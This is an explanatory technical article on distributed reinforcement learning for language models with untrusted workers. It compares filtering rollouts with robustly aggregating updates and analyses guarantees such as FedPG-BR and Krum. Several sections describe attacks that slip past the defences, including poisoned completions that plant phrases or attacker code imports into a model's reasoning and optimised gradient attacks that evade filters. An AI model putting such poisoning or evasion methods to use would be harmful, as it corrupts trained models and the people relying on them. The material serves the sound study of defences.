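# Open reinforcement learning networks: filtering workers' rollouts or robustly combining their policy updates

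## How do the two designs work, and whom does each trust?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AI developers use it, for example, to teach language models to solve mathematics problems and write code. Most of the computing can go into producing the attempts. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter language model with the help of outside contributors' machines, and producing attempts took about four and a half times as much computation as learning from them. The attempts are also easy to divide among machines, since two machines can work on two problems without exchanging anything.

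In an open reinforcement learning network, anyone may connect a machine, called a worker, and contribute computation to a training run. One party, the trainer, holds the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and applies changes to them. The trainer does not control the workers and may not know who owns them, so it has to decide what they should send back.

In the rollout design, workers send back the recorded attempts, and the trainer checks them and computes the changes to the weights. In the update design, each worker also computes a proposed change to the weights and sends back only that. The trainer then combines the proposals using a rule meant to work even if some are bad. Such rules come from federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send only the resulting model changes to a central server, which is the equivalent of the trainer.

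### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A policy is the system being trained, treated as a rule that assigns each possible action a probability. A policy with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of one attempt. It contains the prompt or states, the tokens or actions chosen, and the reward, which is a number that scores the attempt. In mathematics training, the reward is often 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 otherwise. In coding, it is often 1 if the program passes every test.

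Training tries to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of rollout $\tau$ under the current policy and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. The obvious move is to differentiate this and step uphill. But nobody can sum over every possible rollout, and the plain derivative, $\sum_\tau R(\tau) \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$, is not in the form of an average that sampling could estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way round this. Since $\nabla p = p \nabla \log p$, the derivative becomes an average after all:

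$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

The policy gradient is an average over many rollouts. Each rollout contributes the direction in weight space that would make its actions more probable, multiplied by its reward.

The probability of a rollout also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but those terms do not involve $\theta$, so they drop out of the derivative. A trainer can therefore compute the gradient from a stranger's rollout without access to the stranger's environment. It needs only the recorded states and actions, the reward, and its own copy of the weights. The rollout design depends on this. However, the expectation is an average over rollouts that the current policy produced. Someone who writes a rollout by hand, or takes it from another model, changes what the trainer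 is averaging, and computing the reward correctly does not fix that.

Weighting updates by raw reward makes them noisy, so in practice the trainer subtracts a baseline from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the rollout did than usual. The update makes the recorded actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly the rollout affects the update.

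Older methods often trained a second network to predict the usual reward, and that network could be about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which INTELLECT-2 also used. GRPO samples a group of $G$ completions of the same prompt, scores them, and compares them with each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

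In the basic version, every token of completion $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$. The full method also limits how much a large shift in a token's probability can improve the objective, and penalises drift from a reference model.

If one completion in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a second completion is also right, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. The first completion's influence falls by more than 40%, even though its text is the same. Anyone who supplies some of a group's completions therefore has some control over how much weight the others get.

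The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In a group of 16, a single correct answer has an advantage of 3.87, whereas if eight are correct, each of those has an advantage of 1. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

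### One round of each design

In the rollout design, each round begins when the trainer publishes the current weights. A worker downloads them, takes some prompts, runs the policy, and uploads the completions. Either the trainer scores each completion, or the worker scores it and reports the result. The trainer, or a validator (a trusted or paid party that checks contributions before anyone uses them), discards completions that fail its tests. The trainer then groups the remaining completions, computes the advantages, calculates the gradient on its own hardware, and publishes the updated weights. Meanwhile, workers can keep generating with slightly old weights, but those rollouts come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

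The update design also starts with the trainer sending out weights and the workers generating rollouts, but the rollouts stay on the workers. Each worker scores its rollouts, computes the advantages, averages the gradients over its own batch, and sends the trainer one vector with an entry for every weight. The trainer combines the workers' vectors and updates the policy. FedPG-BR, which Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) present in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, uses this design for cases such as hospitals that cannot share patient records. The trainer never sees the text, actions or rewards, so it receives only a list of numbers from a worker that misreported its rewards or never ran the policy at all.

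Some update designs go further and let the worker take many training steps before reporting. What it then sends is a pseudo-gradient, the change in its weights over the whole stretch. *DiLoCo*, a method of this kind for training language models, has a simple form that *SNOO* (2025) writes out as pseudocode. Worker $i$ copies the shared weights $w_t$, runs $K$ local steps to reach $\tilde{w}^{(i)}_{t,K}$, and reports

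$$s^{(i)}_t = w_t - \tilde{w}^{(i)}_{t,K}$$

The system averages these differences and passes the average, as if it were a gradient, to a second, "outer" optimizer that adds momentum from earlier rounds. If $K = 1$ and the worker uses plain gradient descent, the pseudo-gradient is the ordinary gradient times the learning rate. With larger $K$, the machines communicate far less often.

The saving makes the result harder to audit. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) notes that the worker's optimizer maintains running statistics that the worker never transmits. To reproduce a pseudo-gradient, a checker would therefore need the optimizer's starting state and the whole local data stream in order, and would have to repeat all $K$ steps. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty if the worker generates fresh rollouts between local steps, because all but the first batch then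 come from intermediate policies that the trainer never held.

A third arrangement has no separate trainer. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) analyses a decentralised form of GRPO in which all nodes exchange completions. Each node then acts as its own trainer, scoring everything it received and updating its own model. For most purposes this arrangement belongs with the rollout design, because the nodes exchange text.

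Who does what, then, comes out as follows.

| Computation | Rollout design | Update design | Completions exchanged, no trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the policy | Worker | Worker | Every node |
| Reward | Trainer, or worker subject to a check | Worker | Each node, for all completions it receives |
| Advantage | Trainer | Worker | Each node |
| Gradient | Trainer | Worker | Each node |
| Weight of each contribution | Trainer, through the advantage and any filter | Worker within its own batch; trainer between workers, through the combining rule | Each node |
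| Change to the weights | Trainer | Trainer | Each node, to its own copy |

Real systems that filter rollouts can still give workers much of the control they would have in the update design. In INTELLECT-2, workers run the generated code themselves and report values that include rewards and advantages, which validators test against preset bounds. Within those bounds, a worker that supplies its own advantage chooses the direction and strength of its influence on the policy.

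Both designs with a trainer require everyone to trust it. Fan and colleagues assume a trustworthy central server, as does most of the literature on combining updates. In the update design, the trainer must also assume that most workers are honest, because no rule can distinguish a dishonest majority from an honest one using the vectors alone. This is a strong assumption in a network that anyone can join with as many machines as they can afford. In the rollout design, the trainer can run the reward, advantage and gradient code itself, so the arithmetic needs no honest majority. But the trainer must assume or check that the completions came from the policy, and it must assume that the reward function measures whatever matters in them. Whether the second assumption is safe depends on the task, since a reward function that compares final answers does not check the reasoning behind them.

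How the trainer assigns prompts also matters. Blagoev and colleagues distinguish horizontal assignment, in which workers split the completions for each prompt, from vertical assignment, in which each worker generates all the completions for its prompts. Under horizontal assignment, a dishonest worker's completions are compared with honest ones in the same group. Under vertical assignment, they are compared only with each other, so the worker could pad the group with failures to raise the advantage of one chosen completion, even if the trainer computes every advantage correctly.

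### The choice began as a question of speed

Researchers had to choose between having workers send gradients and having them send rollouts well before anyone worried about untrusted workers. The landmark systems for the two approaches are now dated, but they show what each approach was originally for.

An early system called Gorila ran on 130 machines, with 100 processes that each played a game, learned from it, and sent gradients to central servers. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea on a single computer. In its best-known algorithm, A3C, each of several threads plays its own copy of the game, computes a gradient from its own experience, and applies it to shared weights without waiting for the others. Gradients no longer had to be sent between machines, and the threads' varied experience kept learning stable. With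 16 processor cores and no graphics card, A3C beat the best earlier results on Atari games in half the training time.

Two years later, *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) reversed the division of labour. Its "actors" only play, and send whole trajectories to a central learner. The learner can process many trajectories together in large batches, which graphics cards do efficiently. The system processed 250,000 frames a second, over thirty times as many as A3C on a single machine. It often needed less communication too, because a record of play can be smaller than a gradient. The difference in size is enormous for today's language models. The weights that INTELLECT-2 broadcast took up 62 gigabytes, and an uncompressed gradient for such a model has as many entries as the weights, while a completion is one or several pages of text.

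By the time a trajectory arrives, the learner's policy $\pi$ may be several updates ahead of the policy $\mu$ that produced it. IMPALA corrects for this lag by weighting each action by the ratio $\pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x)$, capped at a maximum value. The actor sends its own probabilities $\mu$ along with the trajectory. This is harmless when one laboratory runs all the machines, but an untrusted actor could understate $\mu$ to raise the weight of its own actions up to the cap. A trainer that recomputes the probabilities itself, as INTELLECT-2's does, prevents this particular manipulation, although Jaghouar and colleagues did it because the workers' figures were numerically unstable.

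Research on designs in which workers send gradients has also continued, again to improve efficiency. Tyurin, Spiridonov and Rudenko (2026), in *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, give new algorithms for combining policy gradients from machines that run at different speeds.

### Combining vectors when some are false

The update design relies on its combining rule for defence. Ordinary distributed training averages the workers' updates, which provides no defence. Suppose ten workers each send one number. Nine are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, while the tenth sends −1000. The mean is −99.1, so the trainer takes a large step in the wrong direction.

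If the tenth worker knows what the others sent, it can make the average equal any vector it likes, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The worker multiplies its target vector by the number of workers, subtracts everybody else's vectors, and sends the result. The same method works against any fixed weighted sum that gives every worker a nonzero weight.

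A robust rule replaces the average with a statistic that a corrupted minority can shift only by a limited amount. The simplest is the median, which is the middle value in sorted order, or the midpoint of the middle two. For the ten numbers above, the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the last worker sent minus one billion. For vectors, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, take the median of each coordinate separately, so the result can be a vector that no worker sent.

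The trimmed mean keeps more of the information from honest workers. In each coordinate, it discards a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. With $\beta$ at one tenth, it drops −1000 and 1.2 and returns 0.975. The result is slightly low because the trimming removes an honest high value along with the false low one. The trainer must set $\beta$ in advance to at least the expected share of dishonest workers, or some false values will remain in the average.

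Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, picks a single worker's whole vector. Let $n$ be the number of workers and $f$ the number that may be dishonest. Krum scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, then chooses the vector with the lowest score. With $f = 1$ in the example, Krum scores each number against its seven nearest neighbours. It returns 1.0, which has the lowest score, 0.08, while −1000 scores about seven million.

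Krum compares each vector only with its nearest neighbours because two colluding workers can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the vector closest to all the others. One worker sends a distant vector, which shifts the centre of the whole collection, and the other sends a vector at that shifted centre, which the rule then selects. Ignoring distant vectors stops the first worker from influencing the choice in this way. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, slightly more than a simple honest majority.

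Choosing one vector wastes the rest, so practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

Every rule in this family relies on honest vectors lying reasonably close together, because closeness to the other vectors is the only evidence it uses. The −1000 in the example is easy to detect, and a careful attacker would avoid such an extreme value. Yin and colleagues note that false messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage, even when few machines send them.

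### What a dishonest worker may do, and why

Proofs about robust training need a precise definition of what the adversary can do, and *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) defines the two main models in the literature. A Byzantine worker may do anything, including ignoring the algorithm, sending any vector, seeing everything the honest workers and the trainer exchange, and coordinating with other dishonest workers. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. In data poisoning, the worker follows the algorithm but uses corrupted data that its owner prepared before training began.

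Boudou and colleagues identify two limits on the second adversary. The vectors it sends must be gradients that some data could produce, and it commits to its dataset in advance, so it cannot adapt to what it sees during the run. These limits may not make it weaker in every system. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that poisoned data can reproduce any gradient attack in one family of systems. In these systems, each participant trains a personal model linked to the others', and the system provably learns well from enough honest data.

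The Byzantine threat model fits the design that combines workers' updates. Data poisoning is only a rough fit for the design that filters rollouts, because a worker in that design sends new data every round and can tailor its completions to changes in the published weights. As in data poisoning, the worker can influence the model only through the updates the trainer computes from its data, but it can also adapt and collude like a Byzantine worker. A theorem that assumes a dataset fixed in advance does not, as it stands, cover such a worker.

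The attacker's purpose matters as much as its powers, because attacks with different purposes leave different traces. The theory of robust rules mostly addresses sabotage, in which an attacker tries to stop the policy from learning or slow it down. A trainer can notice successful sabotage because the average reward stalls or falls, even if it cannot tell which worker is responsible.

An attacker who wants to plant a behaviour, by contrast, needs training to go well. Blagoev and colleagues study workers that submit completions with correct final answers but add something to the reasoning, such as a set phrase, a false equation or an import of the attacker's own code library. These completions get full reward because their answers are correct. GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so training reinforces the extra material along with the solution, while the reward curve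 looks normal to the trainer.

Other workers want to be paid without doing the work, and may have no interest in the policy at all. In the rollout design, INTELLECT-2's checks suggest that its builders expected these workers to run a smaller model, or one that needs less compute, in place of the policy, cut completions short, or choose easy prompts. Each of these leaves traces in the text or its probabilities that a validator can look for. A free rider in the update design has less to fake. It might send an estimate of last round's combined gradient with a little noise added, and a rule that favors updates close to the others could well accept it.

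## What is guaranteed when workers return updates?

A careful attacker can evade a robust rule by sending vectors close to the honest ones. But researchers have proved that whatever a dishonest minority sends, the combined update stays within a certain distance of the honest workers' average. How much this helps depends on the distance, which for policy gradients can exceed the length of the gradient itself.

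### How far a minority can move the combined update

Suppose that $n$ workers each send a vector and that at most $f$ of them are dishonest. Boudou and colleagues call a rule $F$ $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n - f$ workers,

$$\| F(g_1, \dots, g_n) - \bar{g}_S \|^2 \le \kappa \, \lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$$

Here $\bar{g}_S$ is the average of the vectors in $S$, and $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_S)$ is their variance along the direction in which they vary most. The trainer does not know who is honest, so the inequality must hold for every set that might be the honest one. The coefficient $\kappa$ depends on the rule and on $n$ and $f$, while the variance depends only on the honest workers. Taking square roots shows that attackers can move the result by at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$ standard deviations of the honest workers' vectors.

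In the earlier example, nine honest workers sent numbers averaging 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.115, and a tenth sent −1000. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) gives the trimmed mean a coefficient of

$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

which is 0.84 for one liar in ten. So no tenth number, however cleverly chosen, could move the output more than about 0.11 from 1.0. (The −1000 moved it by 0.025.) But if the honest numbers had been ten times as spread out around the same average, the limit would be about 1.06, and the guarantee would no longer settle even the sign of the result.

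*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule has a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose up to three of ten workers may be lying, and seven workers send 0 while three send 1. If the seven are the honest ones, their variance is zero and the rule must output exactly 0. But three of the zeros could be the lies. Then the honest workers sent four zeros and three ones, their average is 0.43, and an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.75 times their variance. The trainer receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot reduce the error in the second case without introducing one in the first.

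With three liars in ten, the trimmed mean's formula gives a coefficient of 7.9, about ten times this minimum. The true value may be lower, since Bareilles and colleagues list the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as open problems. The rules differ more when liars are rare. With one liar in a thousand, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls to 0.006, whereas *Fixing by Mixing* shows that the coefficients of Krum and the median stay of order 1 however few liars there are. The paper's remedy is nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, including itself, before the rule runs. This reduces the rule's coefficient to the order of $f/n$.

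*Fixing by Mixing* measures spread by total variance, summed over all coordinates, and the trimmed mean's formula uses this measure too. Total variance equals the largest variance in any direction when the vectors are single numbers, but for a model with billions of weights it can be enormous even if the vectors vary only modestly in any one direction. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, introduced the stricter version, which uses the largest variance, and a rule, SMEA, that achieves a coefficient of order $f/n$ under it. SMEA averages the subset of $n-f$ vectors whose largest variance is smallest. A direct search for that subset must check 120 candidates when three workers in ten are liars, but about $3 \times 10^{25}$ when thirty in a hundred are, so SMEA is more useful in proofs than in large networks.

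The limit on each update implies a guarantee for training as a whole. If every honest worker computes its exact gradient, robust gradient descent reaches a point where the squared length of the gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$, plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps. $G^2$ bounds the spread between the honest workers' exact gradients. If they all have the same objective, $G$ is zero and the attackers can only delay training. In an open network whose workers all draw prompts from one pool, the honest workers do have the same objective, but they cannot compute exact policy gradients, because that would mean averaging over every possible rollout.

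### Why policy gradients give attackers more room

The simplest possible policy chooses between two actions and has one weight, the log-odds of the rewarded action. If it currently chooses that action 1% of the time, the true gradient is 0.0099. Failed rollouts have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, while each success contributes 0.99. The standard deviation of a single rollout's estimate is therefore 0.098, ten times the true gradient. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline cuts the variance by only about 2%, because nearly all of it comes from the rare successes.

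If each worker averages 100 rollouts, honest workers' gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.0098, roughly the size of the gradient they are estimating. If three in ten workers lie, even a rule with the smallest possible coefficient allows an error 86% as large as the gradient. The trimmed mean's coefficient allows an error 2.8 times as large as the gradient, which is enough to reverse the update. With 10,000 rollouts per worker, these errors fall to 9% and 28% of the gradient. The allowed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts per worker, so halving it requires four times as many rollouts from every honest worker.

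Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR to resist attacks that exploit this noise. In a variance attack, colluding workers use their own gradients to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest workers' gradients. They then all send a vector shifted as far from the mean as ordinary noise would explain, so each looks like an honest worker with an unlucky sample. The small shifts add up when the workers repeat this every round.

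### How FedPG-BR filters gradients

FedPG-BR tries to shrink the crowd in which attackers can hide. A round of training goes as follows.

1. The trainer sends its current weights $\theta_0$ to $n$ workers.
2. Each honest worker generates $B$ rollouts with those weights, averages their policy gradients, and returns the average. A dishonest worker returns anything it likes.
3. The trainer finds the vectors that lie within a threshold of more than half of all the vectors. It averages these and takes the one nearest to that average as its reference.
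4. It drops every vector farther than the threshold from the reference and averages the rest, which gives $\mu$.
5. Starting from $\theta_0$, the trainer takes a random number of steps, generating new rollouts of its own for each.

The threshold is $2\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$, where $V = 2\ln(2n/\delta)$, $\sigma$ is the farthest any single rollout's gradient can lie from the true gradient, and $\delta$ is the failure probability the trainer accepts. Averaging over $B$ rollouts reduces the noise in honest workers' vectors, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ they all lie within half the threshold of the true gradient. If fewer vectors pass the filter than there should be honest workers, the trainer filters again with a wider threshold of $2\sigma$.

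In step 5, the trainer reuses the workers' average instead of asking for a new one at each step. With one new rollout $\tau$ per step, the direction at weights $\theta_k$ is

$$v_k = g(\tau \mid \theta_k) - \omega \, g(\tau \mid \theta_0) + \mu$$

The difference between the first two terms estimates how much the gradient has changed since the round began. Both use the same rollout, so much of the noise cancels. The weight $\omega = p(\tau \mid \theta_0)/p(\tau \mid \theta_k)$ corrects for sampling $\tau$ from the new policy instead of the old one. The number of steps averages $B$, so the trainer generates about as many rollouts per round as one worker does, and it needs its own copy of the environment to do so. Any error that gets through the filter stays in $\mu$ for the whole round.

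The filter has a small flaw. In the worst case, it can drop an honest vector that lies within half the threshold of the true gradient, although Fan and colleagues argue that it keeps all such vectors. Suppose there is a single weight, the true gradient is 0 and the threshold is 2. Six honest workers send 1, a seventh sends −1, and three attackers send 3, 3 and 1.25. All ten numbers lie within 2 of more than half of the numbers, counting themselves. Their average is 1.225, so the reference is the nearest number, 1.25, and the filter drops the honest −1 while keeping all three attackers' numbers. The remaining numbers average 1.47, which is worse than the plain average. The supervised-learning filter that FedPG-BR adapts has wider margins, which would avoid this but make the constants in the guarantee larger.

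### What the theorem promises

The guarantee requires a trustworthy trainer, a dishonest share $\alpha = f/n$ below one half, and identical environments for all workers. It also requires the bound $\sigma$ to hold for every rollout under every policy, which is much stronger than a limit on the average deviation. The policy must change smoothly with its weights, and the importance weights $\omega$ must have bounded variance. The algorithm runs for $T$ rounds and outputs the weights from one of them, picked at random. Under these conditions and with a suitably small step size, Fan and colleagues bound the expected squared length of the gradient at those weights:

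$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{2\Psi\,[J^* - J_0]}{T B^{1/3}} + \frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2 nB} + \frac{96\,\alpha^2\sigma^2 V}{(1-\alpha)^2 B}$$

From left to right, the terms represent unfinished training, sampling noise from honest workers, and the effect of dishonest workers. $J^*$ is the best attainable average reward, $J_0$ is the starting average reward, and $\Psi$ depends on the smoothness of the problem. Only the first term falls as training continues. A small gradient does not imply a good policy, since the gradient also vanishes at poor local optima.

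With ten workers, three of them dishonest, and 100 rollouts each, the theorem requires $\delta$ to be at most $1/(5nB) = 0.0002$. Then $V = 2\ln(100{,}000) = 23.0$, and the dishonest workers' term is $96 \times 0.09 \times 23.0\,\sigma^2 / (0.49 \times 100) = 4.06\,\sigma^2$. The noise from honest workers is 250 times smaller. The table repeats the calculation for 10,000 rollouts per worker. Its last row applies a correction from Fan and colleagues' revised proof, which multiplies the whole right-hand side by 4.

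| Term, with 3 of 10 workers dishonest | $B = 100$, $\delta = 0.0002$ | $B = 10{,}000$, $\delta = 0.000002$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sampling noise | $0.016\,\sigma^2$ | $0.00016\,\sigma^2$ |
| Dishonest workers | $4.06\,\sigma^2$ | $0.057\,\sigma^2$ |
| Dishonest workers, corrected proof | $16.2\,\sigma^2$ | $0.23\,\sigma^2$ |

A bound of $4\sigma^2$ can be meaningless because an untrained policy may already meet it. If rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, a failed rollout has a gradient of exactly zero. Every rollout's gradient is assumed to lie within $\sigma$ of the true gradient, so the true gradient's squared length is at most $\sigma^2$, even before training. Under the corrected proof, the dishonest workers' term drops below $\sigma^2$ only at about 2,050 rollouts per worker per round.

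This is a weakness of the bound, and the filter may do much better. If three surviving attackers are each as far from the true gradient as the analysis allows, simple geometry gives a squared error in $\mu$ of about $0.19\sigma^2$ at $B = 100$. Much of the rest of the bound comes from how the proof adds up errors.

Recruiting more workers does not solve the problem. As $n$ grows, the honest-noise term shrinks, but the dishonest workers' term, which depends on their share, rises slightly through $V$. Only larger batches or a smaller dishonest share reduce that second term. Under this bound, a thousand workers are no safer than ten if 30% are dishonest in both cases.

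### FedPG-BR in practice

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and making a two-legged robot run. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 16 or 64 units. Three of the ten workers were dishonest. They either sent random vectors, chose random actions and computed gradients from the results, or multiplied their true gradients by −2.5. That factor is just enough to reverse a plain average, because seven honest gradients plus three multiplied by −2.5 add up to about −0.5 times one honest gradient.

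Two comparison methods that used plain averaging did worse with these ten workers than one honest worker did alone, and under some attacks they did not learn at all. FedPG-BR did about as well when three of the ten workers were dishonest as when all ten were honest. It also withstood the variance attack.

In another experiment, the attackers had full knowledge of the filter. They used their own gradients to estimate the true gradient and the spread of honest workers' gradients. They then all sent the estimated gradient plus three times the estimated spread, aiming for the edge of what the filter would accept. The attack reduced FedPG-BR's performance only slightly.

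None of these runs met the theorem's conditions, however. Batches contained 12 to 50 rollouts, and $\delta$ was 0.6, but the theorem requires 0.0004 or less for a batch of 50. The larger $\delta$ makes the filter stricter. At 48 rollouts, the threshold is about $0.76\sigma$, compared with $1.34\sigma$ for a permitted value. Each worker's budget for the whole training run was 5,000 or 10,000 rollouts, so the batch of 10,000 in the table would have used all of it in one round. The experiments are evidence that the filter works against particular attacks, but there is no useful proven guarantee for the settings they used.

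### Attacks that get past the filter

The attackers who knew the filter carefully chose the distance of their updates but not the direction. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) introduces the Normalized attack, which searches for both. Each round, the attack starts from the direction of the honest combined update and adds a push that opposes the sign of the average gradient in every coordinate. It adjusts first the strength of the push and then the length of the malicious vectors, each time to turn the combined update through the largest possible angle. The combined update can change direction while keeping an ordinary length.

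With 9 of 30 workers dishonest, the attack cut FedPG-BR's score on the pole-balancing task from 500 to 101.4. Two older attacks that did not optimise the direction had little effect on FedPG-BR. The attack also cut the coordinate-wise median's score on the spacecraft task from 219.3 to −33.3. These attackers knew every honest worker's update, which is a strong assumption. When they knew only their own updates and the combining rule, FedPG-BR's score still fell to 242.6.

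Fang and colleagues also propose a defence. The trainer sorts workers into groups by hashing their identities, and each group trains its own policy with a robust rule. At test time, each policy chooses an action, and the system takes the majority choice. For continuous actions, such as forces, it instead takes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the proposed actions. With five groups, the defended system scored 500 on the pole-balancing task under the Normalized attack, the same as without an attack.

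The proof behind this defence covers far fewer attackers than the experiment had. A dishonest worker can at worst take over its whole group, so the vote is guaranteed to survive only if the winning action has a large enough lead. With five groups in full agreement, the theorem tolerates two dishonest workers. The experiment had nine, enough to place at least one in every group, so the good result depended on the robust rules inside the groups, where plain averaging remained vulnerable. The limit of two applies to workers, not owners, so one person with three machines in an open network can exceed it. The defence also requires the network to train and run five policies, each with a fifth of the workers.

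Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, showed that attackers can damage such an ensemble while knowing much less. The attackers see only their own rollouts and past updates. Each computes its honest update, finds the states where the policy is nearly undecided between actions, and adds a push toward one fixed action in those states. It then rescales the result to the length of the honest update and clips every coordinate to a range based on its own history. On the spacecraft task, the attackers intervened in only about 5.7% of states.

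Ten of the thirty workers were dishonest, and each of the ensemble's five groups had two of them. The table shows how many points of reward the trained policy lost, first for a single policy and then for the ensemble. The columns are not comparable because the tasks have different reward scales.

| Combining rule | Spacecraft landing | Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
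| Plain average | −57 / 80 | 351 / 121 | 2 / 3 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 / 219 | 71 / 195 | 114 / 111 |
| Median | 434 / 176 | 285 / 151 | 43 / 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 / 174 | 313 / 324 | 6 / 66 |

These results are averages of three runs, and some of the pattern is probably noise. Plain averaging is probably not the safest rule for a single policy on the spacecraft task, even though the attacked policy did better than the clean one there. The attack largely failed against some rules on pole balancing, and it had difficulties on tasks with continuous actions. Choosing undecided states did more damage on average than choosing random ones (219 points against 116), but the random choice did more damage in one of the three runs. Every robust rule still lost well over 100 points on the spacecraft task, with and without the ensemble.

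Zheng and Chen tried to detect attackers by looking for workers whose updates kept pushing in the same direction over many rounds. One version rejected only about a third of the malicious updates. Another, which accumulated evidence over time, flagged about 98% of them but also rejected 23% to 32% of honest updates. It also made training worse even when there was no attack.

Attackers may not need to coordinate, either. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) bypassed eight defences using attackers that never communicated, though it targeted classifiers rather than policies. Each attacker used the sequence of global models it had received to decide how strong to make its attack. An open network has to send its weights to every worker, so attackers there would have the same information.

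### When workers send pseudo-gradients

Everything so far assumes that a worker computes its gradient at the weights the trainer sent. If workers take $K$ local steps first, each pseudo-gradient averages over more data, which reduces the noise in honest updates. But the workers also drift apart between synchronisations, which widens the spread of those updates, so *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) treats drift and deliberate attacks as a joint problem.

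Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove that the noise reduction can win. They analyse ordinary federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. The part of their error bound that no amount of further training removes is

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + 6\zeta^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ now bounds the variance of one local gradient and $\zeta^2$ the differences between honest workers' objectives. More local steps reduce the noise but do nothing about the differences. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi had an error that grew in proportion to $K$.

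The improvement depends on small local steps. The theorem caps the local step size at $1/(16LK)$, where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient changes, so a worker that takes ten times as many steps must make each one a tenth as long. It ends up no farther from the shared weights than before, and its pseudo-gradient is close to an average of $K$ gradients at the starting point. A worker could get similar protection by sending one gradient from a batch $K$ times as large. The constants also make the bound too large to be of much numerical use. With identical objectives and the smallest possible $\kappa$ when three in ten workers are dishonest, the bound is $124\sigma^2$ for one step and $1.2\sigma^2$ for a hundred.

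Experiments on two image-classification datasets showed the predicted trend. With 150 workers, of whom 30 were dishonest on one dataset and 15 on the other, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

When a network's membership changes, dishonest workers can be a minority of all workers but a majority of those taking part in a given round. Allouah and colleagues calculate how many workers the trainer must sample at random to avoid this. For 500 rounds at 99% confidence, 26 workers per round are enough if 10% of all workers are dishonest. If 30% are dishonest, the same formula gives 143. The sampling must be random because attackers who choose when to connect could all join the same round.

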